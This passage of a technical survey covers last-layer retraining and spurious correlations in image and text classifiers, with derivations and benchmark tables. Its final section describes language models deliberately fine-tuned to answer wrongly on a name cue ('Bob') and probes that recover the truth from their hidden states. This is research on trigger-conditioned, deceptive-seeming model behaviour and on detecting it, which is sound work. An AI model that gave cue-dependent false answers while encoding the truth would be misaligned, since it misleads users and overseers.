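CivilComments comes closest to a real test. Once the minority groups are removed, every toxic comment mentions an identity and no other comment does, so identity mentions alone determine the label. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 8.4 to 66.5 percent. Without the same refit on a BERT that had not been fine-tuned on the comments, we can't tell how much of the 66.5 percent came from pretraining.

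### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Before deep feature reweighting, the best-known experiments on this question suggested the opposite. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the two classes alternate across five bands.

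They built inputs with 50 coordinates, one of the simple kind and 49 of the five-band kind. Any single coordinate is enough to determine the label. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values among the examples, which breaks its relation to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to chance. Shuffling all 49 others at once did not affect its ranking of the examples and hardly changed the distribution of its logits.

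A network still used only the simple coordinate when there were 249 complex ones. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100 percent accuracy using the complex ones, so neither network size nor dataset size made the complex coordinates too hard to learn.

The same thing happened with images that combined a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, classified the vehicles with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

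Kirichenko and colleagues reply that these results are compatible with theirs. Shah and colleagues used images in which the digit always agreed with the label, and they measured accuracy on ordinary test images rather than what a new last layer could recover. Shuffling a feature shows whether the network's predictions depend on it, but can't rule out that the extractor encodes the feature and the last layer gives it no weight.

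The reply covers the stacked images but not everything in the earlier paper. Shah and colleagues also built a dataset whose simple coordinate was uninformative for 10 percent of examples, which limited it to at most 95 percent accuracy, while each complex coordinate allowed 100 percent. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and reached about 95 percent test accuracy. No combination of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay in the search improved on that.

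Their training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, though, so they must have memorized most of the examples on which the simple coordinate was no help. Earlier sections described the same behavior for minority images in Waterbirds. One difference that may matter is that the proxy indicates the wrong label for the exceptions in Dominoes, while in the noisy dataset it gives no information about the label.

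Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about the features learned by a network with one hidden layer of k units. Its inputs have d coordinates, of which one is simple, one has three bands and the rest are noise. After a constant number of gradient steps, the hidden units' weights on the simple coordinate are about 2/√k in size. Their weights on the three-band coordinate are still close to their random starting values, and are smaller than those on the simple coordinate by a factor that grows roughly as √d.

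For an input with 2,500 coordinates, that is a factor of about 50. The hidden layer barely responds to the more complex feature, so the weakness is in the extractor, not the last layer. The theorem covers only this short early phase, and the network could in principle still learn the feature with longer training.

How far these results carry over to natural data is uncertain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly synthetic images because no one has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Gluing a digit to a photograph makes it clear what the two features are, but it may also make the gap between them larger than it is in practice.

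### Features that training suppresses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested decodability directly, so the reply to Shah and colleagues does not apply to their work. They fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers of a network before and after training, on images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors.

When a network was trained to name one of three properties (shape, color or texture), that property became easier to decode and the other two became harder, though still above chance. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, color was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape was much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, an older image network, shape was even less decodable than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable than texture. In each pair, the more decodable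 property after training was the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network.

Hermann and Lampinen's second experiment is the clearest case of a missing core feature. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half carried a hard one that requires an exclusive-or (XOR), which a network needs at least one hidden layer to compute. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50 to 100 percent and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples.

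The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless for predicting the label. When the easy feature predicted the label correctly 80 percent of the time, the network relied mainly on it, although the hard feature was still more predictive. The hard feature could be reliably decoded from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, while the easy feature could be decoded even when it was unrelated to the label.

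Refitting the last layer would therefore fail in this experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases can be constructed but maintain that networks still represent the core feature well in many challenging practical settings. The two results are compatible because the networks started differently. Hermann and Lampinen's network started from random weights and had to learn an XOR from 256 examples, while a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds has already been trained extensively on ImageNet.

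The remaining disagreement is over which case is more typical, and the benchmarks can't settle it because almost all of them use pretrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen warn that if training suppresses features irrelevant to the current task, pretraining may suppress some that a later task needs.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies a theoretical counterpart, in which the core feature is also an XOR and the shortcut is linear. The paper proves that when the shortcut is present, a number of training examples that theory links to learning the XOR is not enough. It calls it a tenuous assumption that networks learn both features and only weight them badly.

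### Why a good proxy slows the core feature

One explanation for these failures is gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues studied in a 2021 paper. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an example the network already classifies well has a very small gradient, so the network learns little more from it. Bombari and Mondelli list gradient starvation among the proposed causes of simplicity bias.

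A small calculation shows how this depends on the strength of the correlation. With the logistic loss, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. This is 0.5 for every example at the start. Suppose the network has then learned the proxy and nothing else, and that the proxy is wrong for a fraction p of the examples. The loss is lowest when the network gives the wrong label a probability of p on the majority examples, which leaves it with a probability of 1 − p on the exceptions. The core feature fits every example, so every example pulls toward it, and the average pull is

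(1 − p) × p + p × (1 − p) = 2p(1 − p).

| Correlation | Average pull toward the core feature | Share of the pull at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.095 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.020 | 4% |
| 99.5% | 0.010 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Half of the pull toward the core feature comes from the exceptions to the correlation, however few they are. When the correlation is perfect, the pull fades as the network becomes more confident in the proxy, and the network then stops learning about the core feature. This matches the Dominoes results fairly well. The networks learned all three kinds of bottom half at 95 and 99 percent correlation, but at 100 percent they learned only the 7s and 9s, which are easy enough to learn while the network is still learning the digit on top.

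The calculation leaves out memorization. An exception also stops pulling once the network has memorized it, so the true pull in a large network is probably smaller than the values in the table.

Early in training, what matters is which feature grows faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the proxy does if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α reflects how often the proxy occurs with its usual label. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that support the proxy minus the share that contradict it. At 95 percent agreement it is 0.9, so the proxy needs to be only about 11 percent stronger than the core feature to win. At 60 percent agreement it would have to be five times as strong.

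If the network never learns the core feature, it needs a different kind of training, and no general method exists yet. Shah and colleagues found that neither ensembles of independently trained networks nor adversarial training made networks use the complex features. The ensembles failed because every member relied on the same simple feature.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* repeatedly removes the top singular vectors of the weights, which are the directions that dominate learning, from the gradient to push the network to learn other features. This uncovered complex features in a synthetic case of extreme simplicity bias but failed on larger image networks. A related method used there instead improved substantially on earlier methods.

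### Features lost before the last layer

The core feature can also form in an early layer and disappear before the final one. Fitting a new last layer can't detect this, because it uses only the output of the extractor's final layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore joined the outputs of every layer into one long vector. They fitted a linear classifier to it with a penalty that pushes all of a feature's weights toward zero together, kept the few percent of features with the highest scores, and fitted a final classifier to those. Both fits used group-balanced data.

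| Dataset | Refit on last-layer features | Refit on features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| HAM10000 (medical images) | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |

These figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. They are weak evidence that the last layer loses much. The gain on HAM10000 is smaller than the last-layer refit's standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gain on CelebA is larger than the noise, but the result only matches the last-layer refits of Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues.

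On Waterbirds, using every layer gave worse results. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, which suggests that those layers hold most of what is useful. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more of them came from the early layers, which they attributed to strong spurious features in those layers.

Loss can also happen within a single entry of the final vector, as in the skin-lesion entries described earlier that switched from the lesion to the patch. Le and colleagues also made activation maps for the whole refitted network and show three, all for images of benign lesions with a patch. The network's response shifted to the lesion in one image but remained partly on the patch in the other two. They leave open whether logistic regression picks the wrong entries or ERM never learned the lesion well enough.

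After the refit, their accuracy figures were higher for both kinds of lesion with a patch than without one. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the patch still counts as evidence for "benign".

One explanation, which Le and colleagues do not test, is that the two sets of patches differ. The patches on benign lesions were in the original photographs, while the researchers pasted patches onto the malignant lesions. A new last layer fitted to these images could learn to distinguish real patches from pasted ones, a new shortcut introduced by the data meant to remove the old one.

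In their later paper, Le and colleagues look for the core feature in the network's connections. They freeze the trained weights and learn a mask that switches some of them off. They train the mask to spread out images that lie close together because they share a spurious attribute, and to pull together images of the same class. From the resulting accuracy, they conclude that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only invariant features, meaning those that hold whatever the spurious attribute is. If so, a network can contain the core feature even when its final output mixes that feature with the proxy.

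But a ResNet-50 has millions of weights, and choosing a mask means deciding separately whether to keep each weight it covers. Finding a good mask requires training on labels, so some of the subnetwork's ability may come from that training.

### The new classifier also learns

The same objection applies to any probe, a classifier trained on a network's internal features to find out what they encode. A linear probe with more weights than training examples, such as the one DFR trains on Waterbirds, can generally fit any labels. Only its accuracy on new images, not on the retraining set, can therefore show what the features encode.

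Accuracy on new images rules out memorization, but the probe may still have built the feature from generic components that the network never combined for that purpose. For example, the 0-or-1 network had no concept of a dress, yet a probe on its features distinguished dresses from coats with 92 percent accuracy.

A probe can decode a feature from a network that has learned nothing. Hermann and Lampinen found that color was perfectly decodable from the final convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. On another set of images, in which small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger one, a probe on the same layer identified either letter with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing.

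This matters especially for CelebA, because telling blond hair from dark hair depends largely on color. The 85.0 percent for an extractor trained from scratch would be more convincing if Kirichenko and colleagues had also refit the last layer on the same network before training, but their comparison includes only an ImageNet extractor.

Failed probes also need a check, because a linear classifier can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. This may partly explain BERT's 37.4 percent on MultiNLI before training, since the network may already represent the relation between the sentences in a form that a linear layer can't read. In their XOR experiment, Hermann and Lampinen checked for this by trying nonlinear decoders too. These recovered the hard feature barely better than the linear ones did, so it seems to have been missing from that network.

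## Why the retraining data must break the correlation

An extractor may encode both the bird and the background, but nothing in its output marks the bird as the feature that the label stands for. The training images are weak evidence too, since a classifier that uses only the background gets 95 percent of them right. A new last layer therefore adds information the network lacks about which of its decodable features is the intended one. That information has to come from examples in the retraining set where the core and spurious features disagree.

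Suppose the extractor's entry for the bird has the right sign in 90 percent of images and its entry for the background has the right sign in all of them. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and the bird entry's mistakes are unrelated to the background. With plenty of data, logistic regression gives the bird entry a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the background entry a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of retraining images whose background matches the bird. The larger weight decides every image in which the two entries disagree, so the bird entry decides those images only if more than 10 percent of the retraining images have a background that doesn't match the bird.

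| Matching images in the retraining set | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.20 | 4.60 | 0% |
| 95% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

The retrained last layer relies on the background whenever the background predicts the label in the retraining set better than the extractor's encoding of the bird does. So the set doesn't have to be perfectly balanced, and a better extractor can tolerate a stronger correlation. Real extractors output thousands of graded values, so their accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping as it does in this example.

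### Training images and held-out images

Retraining on a group-balanced set can still fail if the extractor has already fitted the images in it. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of the same ERM networks on either a group-balanced subset of the training data or group-balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Refitted on training data | Refitted on held-out data |
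|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 71.5 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 58.0 | 70.1 |

The amount of data can't explain the gap on CelebA. The training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182, so the balanced training subset was more than seven times as large, yet it gave the worse result. On CivilComments, refitting on training data recovered almost nothing.

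Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gap to a shift in the features of the minority groups. By the end of training, the network classifies all 56 waterbirds on land correctly, partly because it has memorized them. Their feature vectors already lie on the waterbird side, for reasons that don't carry over to new images. A last layer fitted to these vectors can keep relying on the background, because the waterbirds on land cause no loss. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the vectors along their two main directions of variation, the minority groups in the validation set overlapped with those in the test set, while those in the training set lay elsewhere.

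If this explanation is right, refitting the last layer on training data should work better when the extractor has never fitted the minority groups. The networks described earlier, which were trained without those groups, allow a test. Refitting their last layers on training data that included the minority groups gave 89.0 percent on CelebA, compared with 80.7 for networks trained on everything, and 66.5 compared with 58.0 on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues write that this variant did better on every dataset, but on Waterbirds it scored 89.9, compared with 90.2 for networks trained on everything. The shift in features therefore seems to matter most on the two larger datasets. On Waterbirds, part of the advantage of held-out data may come from its 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set.

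### A gain without group balance

LaBonte and colleagues found that refitting the last layer can help a great deal even on data with the same imbalance as the training set, which should achieve nothing if the retraining set has to break the correlation. They split the data at random, trained a network by ERM on 95 percent of it, and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5 percent, sampling the classes equally often in both stages. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but lowered it on MultiNLI. The method used no group labels, not even for tuning. They called it a "free lunch" and left the cause open.

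They also measured how many worst-group examples a retraining set needs. On CelebA they started with 92 images from each group and replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total fixed. With a quarter of the blond men left, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67 percent of the total gain over ordinary ERM. This fits the calculation above, in which weakening the correlation was enough.

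*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, which LaBonte co-wrote, set out to explain the free lunch. Its first hypothesis, based on neural collapse and the maximum-margin result, was that the vectors of held-out images would not have collapsed even if those of the training images had. A last layer fitted to the held-out vectors could then move toward the maximum-margin separator, which under some conditions is also the best classifier for the worst group.

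To look for collapse, the researchers measured how widely feature vectors scatter around their class average, relative to the distance between the averages:

NC₁ = (1/C) × tr(Σ_within Σ_between⁺),

where C is the number of classes, the two matrices are the covariances within and between classes, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would make NC₁ zero. The vectors they used have about 100,000 entries for a ResNet-50, and storing the two matrices would take 150 gigabytes, so they estimated the trace from a few random vectors. NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even in runs more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

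The results didn't support the other half of the hypothesis either. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set predicted its test accuracy poorly, with a correlation below 0.3 for every Waterbirds group, about 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. These correlations are rough because they come from three runs. The stronger evidence is that the refitted layer had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps, so the margin theory describes a solution that the refit doesn't reach.

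### Group balance as the explanation

The experiment that led to a different hypothesis varied the group ratio, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. It set the ratio separately for the ERM training set and the held-out set, at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, with equal class sizes and a fixed amount of data in each stage. The ERM baseline also trained on the held-out data, so the refit did not benefit from having more data.

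Refitting the last layer brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. With a less balanced held-out set, the refit did worse than ERM. Refitting on data with a given group ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM trained at that ratio. This match was clearest on CivilComments and looser on CelebA. A Swin transformer, a more recent kind of image network, gave similar results to the ResNet-50 on the two image datasets.

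The gain from refitting the last layer without balancing the groups depends mostly on the baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes during ERM by drawing examples of the rarer class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Their refit thus improved on a damaged network, and it could do so because fitting one linear layer does not have the same instability. In later experiments that left the classes unbalanced in both stages and refitted on data with the training set's group ratio, the refit was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets, allowing for variation between runs.

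On Waterbirds, the later paper points to the validation set that LaBonte and colleagues used for refitting, in which each class is split evenly between land and water. But they also ran the 95–5 split on the training images alone, and the validation set does not explain those runs.

Balancing the classes can make the groups more nearly equal without any group labels. LaBonte and colleagues used half of each validation set for refitting, and the group counts of those sets determine how much more equal the groups become. In this table, the first three columns of figures are shares of the retraining data and the last three are worst-group accuracies, all in percent.

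| Dataset | Share of each group if equal | Smallest group, unbalanced | Smallest group, classes balanced | Refit, unbalanced | Refit, classes balanced | Refit, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 25.0 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | 25.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 16.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

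Balancing the classes gives equal groups on Waterbirds and nearly equal groups on CivilComments, and on both it does about as well as balancing the groups directly. On CelebA it triples the share of blond men, but only to 3 percent, and the refit stays 13 points behind group balancing. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

Among the 64 combinations of balancing method, stage and dataset in the later paper, three refits are exceptions, beating every ERM network by more than one standard deviation. With only three runs per combination, these exceptions are weak evidence. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, also concludes that better group balance drives the gains, but Zhang is a co-author of the later paper, so this is not independent support.

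### Weighting examples by the network's mistakes

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) tries to balance the groups with loss weights instead. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, set aside a random 20 percent of the training set, train a network by ERM on the rest, and refit the last layer on the part they set aside. Each of its M examples gets the weight

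μᵢ = β(yᵢ) × exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) × exp(−γ p̂ⱼ),

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label, β(y) is one divided by the number of set-aside examples in class y, and the sum runs over all M examples. The constant γ, zero or larger, controls how strongly the weights favour mistakes. The new last layer w minimizes

Σ μᵢ ℓᵢ + λ‖w − w₀‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and w₀ is the old last layer. The penalty keeps the new layer from moving too far toward the few examples with large weights.

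In Waterbirds, the set-aside part contains about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds. The table shows the weights of two images for γ = 4.4, before they are divided by the sum.

| | Landbird on land, confidently right | Waterbird on land, confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, p̂ | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| exp(−4.4 × p̂) | 0.0128 | 0.802 |
| Class factor β | 1/736 | 1/223 |
| Product | 0.000017 | 0.0036 |

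The waterbird gets about 206 times the weight of such a landbird. A factor of 63 comes from the network's mistake and a factor of 3.3 from the rarity of its class. With γ = 0, only the class factor remains, and AFR reduces to class balancing. At γ = 4.4, the four groups on Waterbirds have 23, 15, 31 and 31 percent of the total weight, while their shares of the images range from 1 to 73 percent.

Unlike JTT, AFR needs no early stopping to find the exceptions. The network was not trained on the set-aside images, so it still misclassifies some of them even when it classifies every training image correctly.

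Large weights reduce the effective sample size, 1/Σμᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally stable average. On Waterbirds, it drops steeply until γ is about 6 and then levels off, because by then the weight is concentrated on a nearly fixed set of badly classified images. Worst-group accuracy peaks at about the same γ and stays well above ERM's at every γ Qiu and colleagues tried, up to 30.

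AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4 percent on Waterbirds, 82.0 on CelebA, 73.4 on MultiNLI and 68.7 on CivilComments. Deep feature reweighting scores six points higher on CelebA and one to three points higher on the other three datasets. AFR adds about 6 percent to the compute needed for ordinary training, while JTT adds about 205 percent.

The gap on CelebA shows that group labels contain information that no function of the network's predictions and the true class can supply. Blond women are the second-worst group and about 16 times as numerous as blond men, so weights based on errors go mostly to them. A small γ gives blond men too little weight, and a larger one gives blond women so much that accuracy on the non-blond groups falls. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to choose the weights from only the ERM network's predictions and the true class, aiming to make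 the groups as equal as possible. It could not balance them either, and the function it learned looked much like AFR's exponential. With weights based on the true groups, refitting on the same images reached 86 percent.

AFR still needs a few group labels, because Qiu and colleagues choose γ, λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, five labeled validation images were enough for nearly the full gain, while deep feature reweighting fitted to the same five images did worse than ERM. When more labels are available, fitting the last layer to them directly can work better, as it did on CelebA.

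### How large the weights should be

Once the extractor is frozen, everything that remains is a linear classification problem, and the best weights depend on how many features there are per example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work this out for two classes of unequal size. In their model, the feature vectors of each class scatter equally in all directions around a centre, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. Let π be the share of the smaller class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. For the square loss, the weight on the smaller class that makes the two error rates equal is

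(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. The second is a correction that disappears when there are many more examples than features. If the smaller class makes up 20 percent of the data, the usual weight is 4. The formula gives 4.2 for δ = 0.02, 7 for δ = 0.2 and 13 for δ = 0.3. One explanation for the increase is that a classifier with many features partly fits each heavily weighted example through its noise, which lowers the loss on that example without helping on new examples of the class.

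Solving their equations for δ = 0.2, with each centre two standard deviations from the origin, gives the following test errors.

| Method | Error on the smaller class | Error on the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Corrected weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discarding examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In this example, keeping all the data matters much more than choosing the exact weight. Discarding examples raises the number of features per example from 0.2 to 0.5, which hurts performance on both classes. In tests on photographs, including one that classified hair in CelebA as straight or not, the best weight also grew as the retraining set shrank.

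This does not contradict the success of deep feature reweighting, which discards examples, because the two cases lie on different sides of a limit. The formula works only while δ, the number of features per example, is below 2π, where π is the smaller class's share of the data. Above that limit, the smaller class has the higher error at any finite weight. For a class with 20 percent of the data, the limit is 0.4 features per example. If something similar holds for groups, the limit for the blond men in CelebA's validation set would be about 0.02, well below the 0.10 features per image that a ResNet-50 gives there (2,048 features for 19,867 images).

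That may be one reason why sampling the groups equally often did so much worse than subsampling there. The comparison is rough, because Stromberg and colleagues analyze classes rather than groups, and because many of the 2,048 features are redundant, so the effective number is smaller.

Equal groups are not always the best target either. In the experiment with group ratios, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* explains this with a finding by Qiao and colleagues (2025) that the best proportions for MultiNLI over-represent the majority groups. Loss of data can't be the cause, because the total stayed fixed. More likely, the groups differ in difficulty as well as size. Equal weights give the groups equal influence on the fit, but not necessarily equal errors. In the earlier example with two loss curves,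 for instance, the best fixed weights were 2/3 and 1/3.

### Whitening and the correlation that remains

The whitening method of Holstege and colleagues, described earlier, brought large gains on Waterbirds even though the background was still correlated with the label in the retraining data. This may seem to show that retraining data need not break the correlation.

A theorem in the same paper helps to show what whitening can and can't do. Its data have a core entry equal to the label plus noise, a spurious entry equal to a spurious attribute plus noise, all multiplied by a scale s, and more entries of pure noise than there are examples. Both noises have the same standard deviation σ, and ρ is the share of examples in which attribute and label agree minus the share in which they don't. As the dataset grows, the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data approaches these weights:

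- core entry: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)
- spurious entry: ρσ² / (s × ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

The scale s cancels when the spurious entry is multiplied by its weight, so a larger proxy no longer contributes more to the score. Suppose the attribute and label agree in 90 percent of examples, so ρ = 0.8. If σ is 0.1, the core feature contributes 0.97 to the score and the proxy 0.02. If σ is 1, the contributions are 0.40 and 0.24. When the core feature is noisy, the whitened classifier still relies on the proxy because the proxy helps predict the label in the data.

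Whitening therefore assumes that high-variance directions tend to be spurious, instead of using evidence about the proxy. This assumption suits the background in Waterbirds, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that it fails for MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may even be needed to judge entailment.

Whitening can also amplify noise. If there are about as many features as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and rescaling greatly magnifies them. Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances to limit this.

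### Finding the proxy without group labels

Other methods use the network's behaviour on held-out data to find signs of the proxy. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), by LaBonte and colleagues, compares the ERM network with a copy from earlier in training. It selects the held-out examples on which the two networks' predicted probabilities differ most, and only these need class labels. It then finetunes the existing last layer on them with the classes balanced. As few as 20 labels can be enough. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of SELF with that of two other ways of choosing the examples.

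| Examples used to adjust the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest disagreement with the earlier copy | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Largest loss under the ERM network | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Refit on balanced groups, for comparison | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Choosing the examples with the largest loss fails on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy there declines during training, contrary to the assumption behind JTT, and the examples with the highest loss may be too hard or wrongly labeled. Choosing examples on which the two networks disagree avoids the problem because it doesn't matter which network relies more on the proxy. LaBonte and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that disagreement is higher on minority examples in either case.

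Random examples do about as well as selected ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments, the two datasets where balancing the classes also mostly balances the groups. On CelebA, results with random examples varied by more than six points between runs, so their 80.2 percent is hard to distinguish from the 83.9 percent for selected examples. Careful selection clearly helps only on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues take the strong results with random examples as a sign that the particular examples in the set matter, as well as group balance. SELF also uses group labels to choose its settings, though 1 percent of the usual number is enough.

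Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe*, try to locate the proxy itself in the feature vectors. For each class, their method collects the held-out examples that the network correctly assigns to it, along with examples of other classes that the network wrongly assigns to it. On Waterbirds, the group for "waterbird" would include waterbirds on water and landbirds on water, which share a background but not a kind of bird. The method then learns a matrix A with a few columns and projects each feature vector v onto the space they span:

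P v, where P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

It chooses A so that the old last layer still predicts the shared class from the projection alone, while the projection stays close to v. In the example with one entry for the bird and one for the background, the projection would keep the background entry and drop the bird. The final step refits the last layer by minimizing

λ × (loss on the full vectors) / (loss on the projections),

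so the new layer has to classify the examples correctly while the projections become useless for prediction.

Shared mistakes don't always indicate a proxy. A landbird that looks like a duck may be misclassified because of its shape. The projection would then capture part of the core feature, and the refit would suppress that part. Zheng and colleagues select held-out examples on which the network is confident. This makes shortcuts easier to detect, but it doesn't rule out confident mistakes of this kind.

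ShortcutProbe uses no group labels to fit the last layer, but it needs class labels for data that the network has not fitted, because a memorized training set contains almost no mistakes to learn from. The data must also be diverse. If every landbird in the held-out set stood on land, no landbird would be misclassified because of water, and the method could not identify the background as a shortcut. AFR would likewise have no exceptions to weight. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 48 images in which bird and background do not match, and without group labels these methods must get most of their evidence against the background from those images.

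## Unused knowledge in language models and trained agents

On the standard benchmarks, a network can misclassify waterbirds on land even though a new last layer could identify the birds correctly from the same features. Language models that give wrong answers and game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal may similarly fail to use what they have learned. The evidence is more mixed than for image classifiers, partly because few researchers have run the same last-layer experiment on these systems.

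### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that give wrong answers only in certain contexts. They fine-tuned eight pretrained language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions, for 96 models in total. If the prompt contained "Alice", the training label was correct. If it contained "Bob", the label followed a systematic error. In the addition dataset, Bob's label is "true" only when the first digit of the sum is one too high. In another dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's label depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Negation words are also the proxy in MultiNLI.

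Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the labels in Alice's prompts, then tested it on Bob's. In Alice's prompts the truth and the model's own answer agree, so a probe could learn to track either one. Early layers encoded little of either. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 percent of the best probe's gain over chance, a rule that needs no examples from Bob.

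They used AUC to measure how well each probe told true statements from false ones. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the AUC gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best of these probes reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that imitates Bob and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's correct answers, so it recovered about 75 percent of the gap.

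The closest counterpart to deep feature reweighting is a probe fitted to the final layer with correct labels. It reached an AUC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's, so the final layer encoded the truth almost equally well for both.

The design favours this result, though. Fine-tuning on Alice's labels rewarded the models for working out the truth, whereas nothing in the Waterbirds training set rewards a network for ignoring the background half of the time. In the addition prompts, the model also processes the sum before it reaches the name. When the wording varied across at least ten templates per dataset, the average recovery of the truth across probing methods on one model fell from 63 to 41 percent, although the best probe hardly changed.

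### A wrong threshold

A more ordinary model can also fail to use what its hidden states encode. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

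The model chooses between YES and NO using the margin m = u·h, where h is its final vector and u is the difference between the output weights for the two words. It answers YES when m is positive. Without any probe, the margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES to every question. Subtracting one constant from the margin, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

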